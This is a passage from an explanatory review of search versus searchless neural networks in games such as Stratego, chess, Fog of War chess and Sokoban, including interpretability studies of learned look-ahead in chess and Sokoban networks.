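Training took 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a week. Training a second network, the belief network, took four chips for four days. It learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player has seen, using self-play games in which the identities of those pieces are known. The total cost was under $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices and used over 30 times as many games.

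During play, Ataraxos chooses each move as follows:

1. The belief network draws possible sets of identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. With 20 legal moves it draws about 50.
2. The program tries every legal move in every one of these worlds, about 1,000 combinations in all. The move network then plays both sides for 39 more moves.
3. The network's value output scores each final position, and the program averages the scores for each legal move.
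4. The program shifts the network's probabilities toward the moves with higher averages and draws its move at random from the result.

The fourth step uses the same kind of update as training, applied only to the current position. If q(a) is the average score of move a and the random mover treats all moves alike, the new probability is proportional to

π(a)^0.91 × e^(45 q(a)).

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search estimates their values at 0.10, 0.12 and 0.05. The new probabilities are about 0.43, 0.56 and 0.01. B becomes the most likely move, but the program still plays A often, which keeps it unpredictable. Without the term that ties the result to the network's own probabilities, B would get more than 99.9 percent because of a 0.02 difference in estimated value.

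Sokota and colleagues measured what each part of the search contributes, using one trained network throughout.

| Version | Seconds a move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| 200 continuations, 10 plies deep | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| 1,000 continuations, 40 plies deep (match version) | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| Match version without the learned beliefs | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| Match version without the tie to the network | 1.26 | 1,733 |

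Search added about 123 points, or an expected score of 67 percent against the network alone. More than half of that gain depended on the belief network. When search wasn't tied to the move network, the program played far worse than it did with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that search then exploits quirks of its own move network that other opponents don't share.

In Go, the corresponding gain for AlphaGo Zero was over 2,000 points, and in Braun's chess program it was almost 1,600. The scales are not comparable, and randomized play tends to compress rating differences, but the contrast is too large for scale alone to explain. One reason is that the Stratego search performs a single update. Extra computing time makes the estimates behind that update more accurate, but it does not let the program plan more deeply.

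Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could study the program between games, while its strategy stayed fixed. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. Niemeijer did not play the full game against the network without search, so the match does not show whether Ataraxos needed search to win.

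He did so in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side. The network alone won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world, scoring 55 percent against the top-ranked player, Niemeijer. With search added, it scored 67 percent against him. He knew its style by then, which should have helped him, but chance could produce a 12-point difference between two series of this length. The results do show that training without search was enough to beat the best humans.

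The largest gain from search came in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own and give each other limited hints. With five players, the network alone reached the maximum score in 27 percent of games, compared with 58 percent when all five players searched. With two players, search raised the rate from 70 to 78 percent.

### Strong play without search

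Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer only on wins and losses in self-play, then deployed the policy with its weights averaged over recent training. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it finished first in all ten weekly standings of the public two-player ladder and beat the two strongest humans by 189 to 67 and 32 to 18. Lisý and Schmid already knew the search-based alternative well, having helped build DeepStack.

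The evidence for Solly, a program for Liar's Poker, is weaker. Players in this game hold hidden digits and take turns either bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands or challenging the last bid. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained Solly with DeepNash's algorithm on reduced versions of the game. Against former Wall Street players, it won 48 percent of hands in the smallest two-player game, 55 percent in a larger one and 54 percent with three players. Each figure comes from only 100 hands, so none differs reliably from an even result. An opponent trained specifically to exploit Solly won 56 percent of hands in the smallest game.

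Solly also played 1,000 hands of that game against each of two OpenAI language models from 2025, winning 60 percent against GPT-4.1 and 55 percent against o3, which reasons at length before answering. Both models chose bids by estimating probabilities for the unknown digits, generally without allowing for bluffing. In another test, language models given Solly's policy as a guide played better and used fewer tokens.

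### Strategy fusion

The obvious way to search with hidden information is to deal the unseen cards at random many times, search each deal as if everyone could see everything, and average the results. This causes an error called strategy fusion.

Suppose a player can take a sure half point, or wait a turn and then name the colour of the opponent's hidden card, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Red and black are equally likely, so waiting is worth 0 on average. Now suppose a program searches by dealing the hidden card at random and playing on as if it were face up. It names red when it deals red and black when it deals black, so it values waiting at 1 and gives up the half point. The value is wrong because the search chooses the colour to match the card, which the player can't see.

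*A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) tested sampling search at Gin Rummy against a fixed rule-based expert. The search never won more than 26 percent of games, while the best network trained through self-play won about 34 percent without search. A version of the search that could see the opponent's cards won 41 percent with 10 simulated games per move and 85 percent with 120.

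Knowing the opponent's cards is a real advantage, so the gap between 26 and 85 percent does not measure strategy fusion alone. The fair version also treated every possible deal of the unseen cards as equally likely, ignoring what the opponent's choices revealed. It combined situations that the searching player could not tell apart, which limits strategy fusion at that player's own decisions. The result shows that random sampling can hurt play more than it helps, but it does not establish which error did the most damage.

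Ataraxos avoids strategy fusion in its simulated games because its move network chooses each side's moves using only what that player would know. The network therefore cannot pick one move when the hidden piece is a Bomb and another when it is a Spy.

### Legends of Code and Magic

Legends of Code and Magic is a card game built for programming competitions. At the start of a battle, the opponent's cards could be in about 2^101 different states, or 2.5 × 10^30. ByteRL, the champion program, chooses its moves with a neural network alone, without search.

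In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) trained a network to imitate the runner-up program. Playing its preferred move each time, the network won 26.8 percent of games against ByteRL. With search, it won 51.35 percent over 10,000 games, within the official limit of 200 milliseconds a move. Search added about 184 Elo points.

The program generates plans for its whole turn and tests each one in many sampled worlds. In each world it plays out one reply by the opponent and scores the result with its value network, then it averages the scores across worlds. Because the same plan is used in every world, strategy fusion can't arise within the turn. Considering more plans kept helping, but sampling more than 32 worlds or looking further ahead did not. Much of the gain therefore came from checking how complete turns would end.

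These results cover only battles, with ByteRL choosing both decks. Rubin's program also used more memory than the competition allowed, and its network was trained to imitate a weaker program, so search had many mistakes to correct.

Rubin also trained attackers to exploit each program. The attackers won about 90 percent of games against ByteRL, 62 percent against a version of the search with 16 sampled worlds, and 69 percent against one with 64. Search made the program stronger and harder to exploit, but the 64-world version was easier to exploit than the 16-world version, even though it was stronger in ordinary play. Both search versions knew the opponent's deck list in this test.

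### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. A player often has a million possible positions to consider. Methods like those in Libratus must also include every position the opponent might think possible, every position the player might then think possible, and so on. In this game, that set can reach 10^18 positions.

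Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro, described in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2026), cuts this chain short. It stores all the positions consistent with what it has seen, samples a few hundred, and drops a position when it knows that the opponent knows that it has ruled the position out. It then solves the remaining game approximately with a variant of regret minimization, requiring the same strategy in positions a player can't tell apart, and keeps adding to the tree until time runs out. Obscuro had no training of its own and takes its position scores from Stockfish 14, which evaluates ordinary chess. Those scores assume that both players see everything, so some strategy fusion remains beyond the edge of the tree.

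Obscuro, running on consumer hardware, beat the top-ranked human 16 to 4. Zhang and Sandholm also had versions with different thinking times play each other, with 10,000 games for each pair.

| Seconds a move | Score against half that time | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 | 52.3% | 16 |
| 8 | 52.4% | 17 |
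| 16 | 52.3% | 16 |

Each doubling of thinking time helped, but the gain per doubling eventually fell to about a third of its early size. In total, 256 times as much thinking time added about 240 points. In a separate test, replacing Stockfish's evaluation with a simple count of material and visible squares weakened it by about 260 points. A good evaluation therefore added about as much strength as all the extra thinking time, even though Stockfish's creators credit its strength to search.

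### What decides whether search pays

Whether search works with hidden information depends more on whether the best move is the same across samples than on the number of hidden possibilities. Stratego and Legends of Code and Magic have far too many possibilities to list, but a few dozen well-chosen samples were enough for a useful search in both. Rubin tested this with three measures from earlier research. In Legends of Code and Magic, two sampled worlds usually produced the same winner, neither side was strongly favoured, and the number of possibilities fell quickly as players revealed cards. All three make errors such as strategy fusion less harmful. These errors do much more harm in poker, because a single hidden card can reverse the result.

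Exact calculation also helps more in some games than in others. Fog of War chess often reaches positions where one player sees nearly everything and can win by force, and look-ahead works there much as it does in ordinary chess. A strong Stratego player has to stay unpredictable over hundreds of moves, and a search that follows its own estimates too closely plays worse, as happened with the version of Ataraxos whose search was not tied to its network.

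Search also needs a fast simulator and enough time to use it. Ataraxos simulates up to 40,000 moves in just over a second. Generals.io also has a fast simulator, which runs at over 40 million frames a second on one GPU, so simulator speed alone does not explain why a policy network was enough there.

The starting networks differed in strength, which complicates all of these comparisons. Rubin's network was well behind its opponent and gained 184 points from search, while the Ataraxos network was probably already close to the best human play and gained 123. None of these experiments varied the game while holding the network's relative strength constant, so any claim about which features of a game make search worthwhile is still a hypothesis based on a handful of cases.

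## Chess networks that play without search

Networks for Stratego and Generals.io beat the best humans without search. Chess is a harder case, because exact calculation decides so many games and search programs are so strong. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of whether training could replace search in chess. Their idea was to use search only during training and have a network reproduce its results during play.

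### ChessBench

Ruoss and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, downloaded 10 million human games from Lichess. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, has 15.3 billion scored moves from about 530 million positions. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed 24 years to produce it.

Each score is a win percentage, which the researchers calculated from Stockfish's score in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn):

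win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)).

A one-pawn lead corresponds to a win percentage of 59, and a five-pawn lead to 86. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100 into 128 equal bins and trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict the right bin. The networks receive a position as 77 characters, with almost no information about earlier moves.

They compared three things a network could learn to predict:

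- **Action values.** The network gets a position and one legal move, and predicts Stockfish's score for that move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the highest score.
- **State values.** The network gets only a position and predicts its score. The program tries each legal move, scores the position that follows, and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
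- **Behavioural cloning.** The network gets a position and predicts the move Stockfish rated best. The program needs only one run.

When networks of 9 million parameters were trained on the same million games, those that predicted action values were 235 Elo points stronger than those that predicted state values and 492 points stronger than those trained by behavioural cloning. Most of the lead over state values came from having more training data, since a position with 30 legal moves supplies 30 action values but only one state value. When every network was trained on 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value networks were equally strong, and both were still about 250 points ahead of behavioural cloning. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that cloning does worse because its training label contains only the best move, with no information about whether the other moves were nearly as good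 or lost a queen.

The largest network solved 95.4 percent of the 10,000 puzzles in the main test. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles began from a position in the training data, so the networks did not simply memorize positions.

### Ratings with and without search

To rate the networks, Ruoss and colleagues had each pair of players in the table below play 400 games. They set the scale by giving the 270-million-parameter network a rating of 2,299, its Lichess rating against other programs. "Policy only" means playing the move with the highest probability, and "value only" means choosing a move by scoring the position after each legal move.

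| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Milliseconds a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% | 4.5 |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% | 127 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% | 293 |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% | 4.3 |
| Leela, value only | 2,418 | 95.9% | 117 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% | 116 |
| 270M network, action values | 2,299 | 95.4% | 57 |
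| Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move (the teacher) | 2,711 | 99.8% | 1,525 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds a position | 2,935 | 100.0% | 1,501 |

Search raised AlphaZero's Elo rating by 693 points over playing from its policy output alone, and by 478 over playing from its value output alone. For Leela, the gains were 566 and 440 points. By the Elo formula, Leela playing from its value output without search would score about 7 percent against Leela with 400 simulations. The 270M-parameter network was level with Leela's policy output and 412 points below the Stockfish setting whose evaluations it was trained on.

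The two versions of Stockfish in the table use about the same time per move, but the second is 224 points stronger. The first, the teacher, had to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, however bad, while ordinary Stockfish puts more time into the moves that need deeper search.

Ruoss and colleagues describe their networks as orders of magnitude faster than the programs that search, but their timings support this only for Stockfish. Their largest network took about half as long per move as Leela with 400 simulations, which was 559 points stronger. Leela's value-only version took as long as its full search, partly because the program scored the legal moves one at a time.

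### Why the same network rates 2,895 against humans

On Lichess, the 270M network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 over 174 games against only humans, and Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level. Its rating was 2,299 over 228 games against opponents that were almost all programs.

One explanation is that humans and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings form two loosely connected pools. Another is the network's style. Strong players recruited by the researchers found that it sacrificed pieces freely and set opponents difficult problems. In most of its losses to programs, the network made a single tactical blunder that the other program punished. A human in a blitz game has little time to find the refutation. Humans also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. The researchers did not measure how much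 each factor contributes.

The 2,895 rating and Stockfish's 2,935 come from different rating pools, so the 40-point difference doesn't measure a gap in strength. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind. Nobody has rated one at the slow time limits of serious tournaments, and the only games they know of outside online blitz are a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100.

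### How searchless the networks are

All of these networks learned from players that searched. ChessBench used Stockfish, and AlphaZero and Leela used tree search. Their results therefore can't show how well a network would play if it had learned without examples produced by search. The Generals.io program, which learned only from wins and losses, comes closer to testing this.

Scoring every legal move is also a small look-ahead, as in TD-Gammon 1.0. The action-value player relies on the network to predict each move's effect, but still runs it once per move. Only players that use the policy or behavioural cloning choose a move in a single run.

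The 270M network also had help from Stockfish. ChessBench labels every forced checkmate 100 percent, and the top bin starts at a score of about 13 pawns, so a mate in three and an overwhelming position without a forced mate fall in the same bin during training. The network sometimes switched between winning plans until the game ended in a draw. When it rated its top five moves all above 99 percent, the program therefore used Stockfish to confirm this and played the one Stockfish ranked highest. This turns some draws into wins, but it helps only in games the network is already winning.

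A second patch deals with repeated positions. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and the network can't see earlier positions. Before each move, the program checks whether the move would complete a repetition, and if so sets that move's value to 50 percent.

### One network call in 2026

Monroe and colleagues measured how much the extra runs help. They tested Leela-CF, the Chessformer from the engine matches, against the ChessBench networks and Leela-CNN, its convolutional opponent in those matches. They again fixed the 270M network's rating at 2,299.

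| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billion operations a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, one network call | 2,374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF, every legal move scored | 2,466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 |
| ChessBench 9M | 2,044 ± 42 | 86.2% | 14.2 |
| ChessBench 136M | 2,257 ± 36 | 92.7% | 215 |
| ChessBench 270M | 2,299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Leela-CNN, one network call | 2,096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
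| Leela-CNN, every legal move scored | 2,168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 |

With a single network call, Leela-CF rated 75 points above the 270M network while using about 1/56 of the computation. Scoring every legal move added 92 points but took twenty times the computation. The same change added 72 points for Leela-CNN. In ChessBench's tournament, it added 126 points for that tournament's Leela network and 215 for AlphaZero. These gains don't isolate the effect of looking one move ahead, because the two ways of playing also use different outputs of the network, and one output may be better trained than the other.

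The operation counts assume 20 legal moves in a position, which Monroe and colleagues call conservative. Ruoss and colleagues put the average at about 30, so networks that score every move probably need about 50% more operations than counted.

### Where copying a search falls short

Larger networks copied Stockfish better, but the gains shrank. In ChessBench's tournament, going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling to 270 million added 40. Even if every further doubling added 40 points, a network would need about 300 billion parameters to match its teacher. Improving the network's design was a much more efficient way to add strength, as Leela-CF shows. Using more search to label the training data made little difference, at least for a small network. A 9-million-parameter network solved 84.0 percent of the puzzles when Stockfish had 50 milliseconds for each move,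 and 83.3 percent when it had half a second.

Long forced lines remain difficult. Miłosz and colleagues tested the released Leela network that matches Leela-CF on positions with a forced checkmate, playing its most probable move each time. It solved 99.9 percent of mates in one, 98.8 percent of mates in two, 92.6 percent in three, 77.2 percent in four and 58.0 percent in five. The decline is larger than the extra chances for a mistake in a longer mate can explain. If every move in a mate in five were equally hard, 58 percent would mean about 90 percent accuracy on each, compared with more than 99 percent for mates in two.

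Networks that play without search also do worse from unfamiliar starting positions. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game, which makes memorized openings useless. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network on ChessBench's best moves and played it against Stockfish's five weakest settings. The network rated 115 points above Stockfish's level 2 in standard chess but 124 points below it in Chess960, although it still made legal moves more than 99 percent of the time in Chess960.

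The network's Lichess ratings against humans and programs were almost the same in the two games, at 1,550 and 1,571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans also depend on familiar patterns and openings, so they lose as much strength in Chess960 as the network does, while Stockfish searches both games in the same way. Their network is far weaker than the one Ruoss and colleagues trained, so the size of the drop is hard to generalize. However, the 9M ChessBench network, which played mostly against programs on Lichess, fell even further, from 2,054 in standard chess to 1,539 in Chess960.

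### Training for play without search

Miłosz and colleagues argue that a network that will play without search should not be trained to copy one. Visit counts include moves that the search was only checking, so they are a noisy guide to the best move. The training games also came from a player that searched, and a weaker searchless player gets into positions that seldom occur in those games.

They therefore trained the released Leela network further by having it play itself without search. After each move, the program computes

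A = (1 − v_next) − v_now,

where v is the expected score, between 0 and 1, for the player about to move. Suppose the network expects 0.55, and after its move it expects 0.40 for the opponent. The move has turned 0.55 into 0.60, so A is +0.05 and training makes the move more likely.

Training of this kind tends to settle on one move and stop trying the others. In the version with no safeguard, one four-ply opening line ended up with 99.9 percent of the probability. The usual safeguard rewards the network for spreading probability over all legal moves, including terrible ones. The researchers replaced it with what they call prior-directed exploration, a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered promising:

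β Σ π_base(a) log [π_base(a) / π(a)].

π_base(a) is the original network's probability for move a, π(a) is the new one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original gave a move 30 percent and the new network gives it 9 percent, the move contributes 0.36 to the sum. If the new network cuts it to 0.1 percent, the contribution rises to 1.7. Dropping a move that started at 0.1 percent costs almost nothing. The original probabilities came from copying a search, so the network keeps trying moves that the search had thought worth examining.

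The gain in strength was small. After 2,000 training steps, the best version was rated 17 points above the original, with an error of about 8 points. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. The 17-point gain is probably an overestimate, because this version was the best of many configurations. Training with a more common penalty, which also ties the network to the original but lets it concentrate on fewer moves, gained 16 points.

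The new training fixed only near misses. In the researchers' largest puzzle set, the original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions. The training fixed about 41 percent of the errors where the network had given the right move a probability above 30 percent, but none of the 390 where it had given that move less than 5 percent. Search can recover moves that this training could not. A tree search with AlphaZero's selection rule would try a move with a 4 percent probability within a few dozen simulations if the best alternative had an average value of +0.2.

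As a control, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network for 2,000 steps directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on puzzles it had not seen rose from 93.85 to 96.80 percent, about three times the largest gain from self-play. But its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points, and it won 169 of 1,000 games against the original and lost 730. The researchers attribute the drop to a mismatch between the puzzles, which always have a winning move, and the positions in the network's own games, most of which don't.

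A good puzzle score is weak evidence of playing strength. In ChessBench, the 270M network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, 95.4 percent against 95.6 percent, but its rating was 171 points lower.

### How far the gap has closed

The 270M network is rated 2,299 in both tournaments, so ratings from the two can be compared, but small differences are unreliable because the opponents differed.

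| How the player chooses | Leela in ChessBench, 2024 | Leela-CF, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One network call | 2,292 | 2,374 |
| Every legal move scored | 2,418 | 2,466 |
| 400 simulations | 2,858 | Not rated on this scale |

The network in the 2024 column is a stronger starting point than Leela-CNN. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional, but Miłosz and colleagues list a Leela network from the same series, with matching dimensions, as a transformer. If these are the same network, the design had already improved before Leela-CF.

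The gap between searchless play and the 2024 version of Leela with 400 simulations shrank from 566 to 484 points when the player makes a single network call, and from 440 to 392 when it scores every legal move. These gains of 82 and 48 points are not much larger than the errors in the ratings. Programs that search have also improved, and the full engine is over 100 points stronger with Leela-CF than with Leela-CNN. These results give no good evidence that searchless play is catching up with search that uses the same network.

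The evidence lacks a match between a current network with search and the same network without it, at equal computation. Monroe and colleagues rated Leela-CF without search and separately tested it inside the engine, but did not put the two results on one scale. A simple match would give each player 152 billion operations a move. One would use them to score twenty legal moves, and the other to run a tree search of twenty simulations.

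The reverse comparison would take much more computation. With 400 simulations, Leela-CF would use about 3 trillion operations a move. One run of ChessBench's largest network takes about 21 billion, so a searchless player would need a far larger network to use as much computation. Until someone trains and tests such a network, the gap of roughly 400 points reflects both the value of search and the searching player's much greater computation.

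## Look-ahead found inside trained networks

A network that picks its move in a single run, without an external search, might still work out continuations in its layers. It might instead have learned many patterns, such as knight forks and exposed kings, that usually point to a good move without any calculation. These two kinds of network would look the same from the outside, so researchers have read the internal numbers of trained networks and changed them to see whether the chosen move changes too.

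### Three tests on a Leela network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, without Leela's tree search. The network keeps 768 numbers, its activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates them at each layer, so researchers can look for the square that holds a given piece of information.

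Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move, and kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a smaller Leela network does not. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who finds the knight move by calculation has to consider the rook's move to h4 before choosing it. The researchers looked for signs that the network also uses the square where this follow-up move lands.

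The first test swaps activations between two positions:

1. Make a copy of the puzzle with one small change, such as an added or removed piece, that alters this network's preferred move but hardly affects the smaller network.
2. Run the network on the changed copy and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original puzzle, but at one layer replace the activations of one square with the saved ones. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
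4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

At layer 10, a swap on the follow-up's landing square had an average effect large enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Swaps on the changed square and on the first move's landing square also have large effects, which is unsurprising. A swap on the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle would, on average, cut 50 percent only to about 37 percent. The square that matters most changes from layer to layer. In the example, it is the changed square, h6, in the early layers, then h4, and finally g6, where the knight lands.

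The second test disables single links. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and for every pair of squares, each head sets a weight that controls how much information passes between them. One head, L12H12, often passes information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square. Jenner and colleagues set that weight to zero, one of about 1.5 million such weights in the network. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this was enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or lower. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the link mattered less, so it can only be one of several routes.

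Another 78 heads have weights that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. The researchers stopped the heads that match the moving piece from carrying information out of the square where the follow-up move lands. In 60 percent of the puzzles tested, the probability fell by at least as much as in the example above, and blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is consistent with the network working out what the piece could do from its new square.

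The third test uses a probe, a small formula trained to read one fact from a network's activations. Given the first move's landing square, the probe correctly predicted the follow-up's landing square in 92 percent of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. A probe shows only that the information is present, but the other two tests show that the network's choice depends on it.

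The puzzles are a favourable sample. The network solved all of them. In 83 percent, compared with 47 percent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

### Longer lines and alternatives

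Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the tests on the same network with longer puzzles. Information about the player's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh plies of the line) also affected the first move, but the effect weakened for later moves, and the seventh ply appears to be close to the limit. This fits the previous section's finding that a larger Leela network missed more forced checkmates as they grew longer.

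The attention head L12H12 responded to a pattern in which a player moves to a square, the opponent moves to the same square, and the player's next move lands somewhere else. It did so whether the pattern came at the start of the line or a few plies later, so the network seems to have learned a rule that it can apply at several depths. The rule is narrow, since for other sequences the network used other heads or showed little measurable effect.

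Jenner and colleagues examined one line of play at a time, so their tests could not show whether the network compares lines. Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Swapping activations on the follow-up square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split Leela's layers into simpler, interpretable parts and also report "parallel reasoning behavior".

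Cruz cautions that these methods can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned thousands of sacrifice patterns could also mark h4 as part of a pattern and use the mark to choose the knight move.

### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked what move the same network would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. They passed the activations after a given layer through the policy head, leaving out what later layers would have added. They kept the later rescaling steps because the network rescales its activations at every layer. This technique, the logit lens, gave them a complete player for each layer, and they rated these players in a tournament.

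| Move read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

Strength rises quickly at first, hardly changes in the middle layers, and then more than doubles over the last three. The ratings for the middle layers probably understate what those layers have computed, because the layers were trained to provide input to later layers, not to output a move.

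The network also reorders its candidate moves across its layers, rather than settling on one early and growing more confident in it. In one puzzle, the input alone favours queen moves, the early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours a check, and layer 12 favours a quiet rook move. The winning knight sacrifice ranks first only in the final output.

### Correct moves that the network overrides

In other puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first, but the final output ranks another move higher. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these, using nearly the same filters that gave them 23,601 solved puzzles. About 87 percent involve a sacrifice. In 68 percent the network replaces the solution with a quiet move, and almost half of the winning lines end in checkmate.

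With 16 readings for every puzzle, a middle layer could sometimes show the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on the overridden puzzles. Swapping activations on the follow-up's landing square and cutting the single link in L12H12 again had outsized effects. The probe identified the follow-up's landing square with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. The network was still looking ahead, and in 63 percent of cases the correct move remained the top-ranked move until the last step of the final layer.

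In 97 percent of these puzzles, the network's value output was better for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. Scoring the positions after both moves would have exposed the error. That is a one-ply search, and catching such errors may help explain why searchless players gain strength when they score every legal move.

To find out what caused the override, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written formula in Stockfish 8 to calculate how much each legal move would change terms such as king safety and the opponent's threats. For each layer, they averaged these changes, weighting each move by the probability that layer gave it. The late layers gave more weight to safety than the earlier ones. The researchers then computed the direction in the activations that strengthens this preference and pushed the network the opposite way. The best setting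 put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the override, and recovered 71.7 percent of the 8,648 overridden puzzles.

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the solve rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Percentages from Sandmann and colleagues imply that the network had solved only about 280 of the 519 at an earlier layer and then overridden the solution. It had not solved the others at any layer, so the change does more than restore moves the network had already found. It also makes the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because every puzzle has a winning move and many require a sacrifice. It is doubtful that the change would help in ordinary games, since training on puzzles alone made a Leela network weaker in games. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safe moves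 contributes to the override, but weaker evidence that it is the only cause.

Training on these positions would not have taught the network to make these errors. Sandmann and colleagues found that, on the overridden puzzles, the self-play search that supplies Leela's training targets put an average of 93 percent of its visits on the correct move. They think such positions hardly ever came up in training, so the network applied a habit that works well elsewhere. Miłosz and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger Leela network, which ranked the correct move second in 71 percent of the puzzles it failed.

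### Planning in Sokoban networks

The Leela network learned to copy a tree search, so it might have picked up look-ahead from its examples. Networks that play Sokoban had no such examples and learned by trial and error, from rewards for finishing levels and small penalties for each step. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

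Researchers have mostly studied a design whose three layers run three times per move and which carries its internal state between moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Drawn on the grid, the probes' outputs form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and change when one turns out to be blocked.

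Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's weights to the network's state so that it marked the long route. With edits at the third layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 percent of attempts when the edit targeted its own path, and in 80.6 percent when it targeted a box's path. Random edits of the same size succeeded in 28 and 4 percent of attempts, respectively.

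Extra computation before the first move improves the network's plan. Researchers can provide this by showing the network the opening position several times and ignoring the moves it returns. Five of these waiting steps give it 15 more passes through its layers, and Bush and colleagues found that the plan they read with probes matched the network's later moves better over these passes. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues report that six waiting steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percent. The network tended to push the first box too early in levels that it solved only after waiting. More than 16 steps made results slightly worse.

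The trained network also gains planning time on its own by sometimes walking the player in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps, even though each step reduces the reward. The plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When Taufeeque and colleagues added six waiting steps, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced many of the circles.

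Whether this amounts to search depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word for a process that produces several plans, predicts their outcomes and picks the best. They found no stored value for each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this sense. A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, traced the mechanism in the weights and found something closer to it:

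- Certain parts of the network's state each stand for pushing a box in one direction. The network marks a few squares next to boxes and targets, and its weights extend these marks one square at a time.
- Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another route can take over.
- Where two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger mark suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights responsible, both routes stayed active.

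The network has no score for the length of a route. A shorter one usually wins because its marks connect first.

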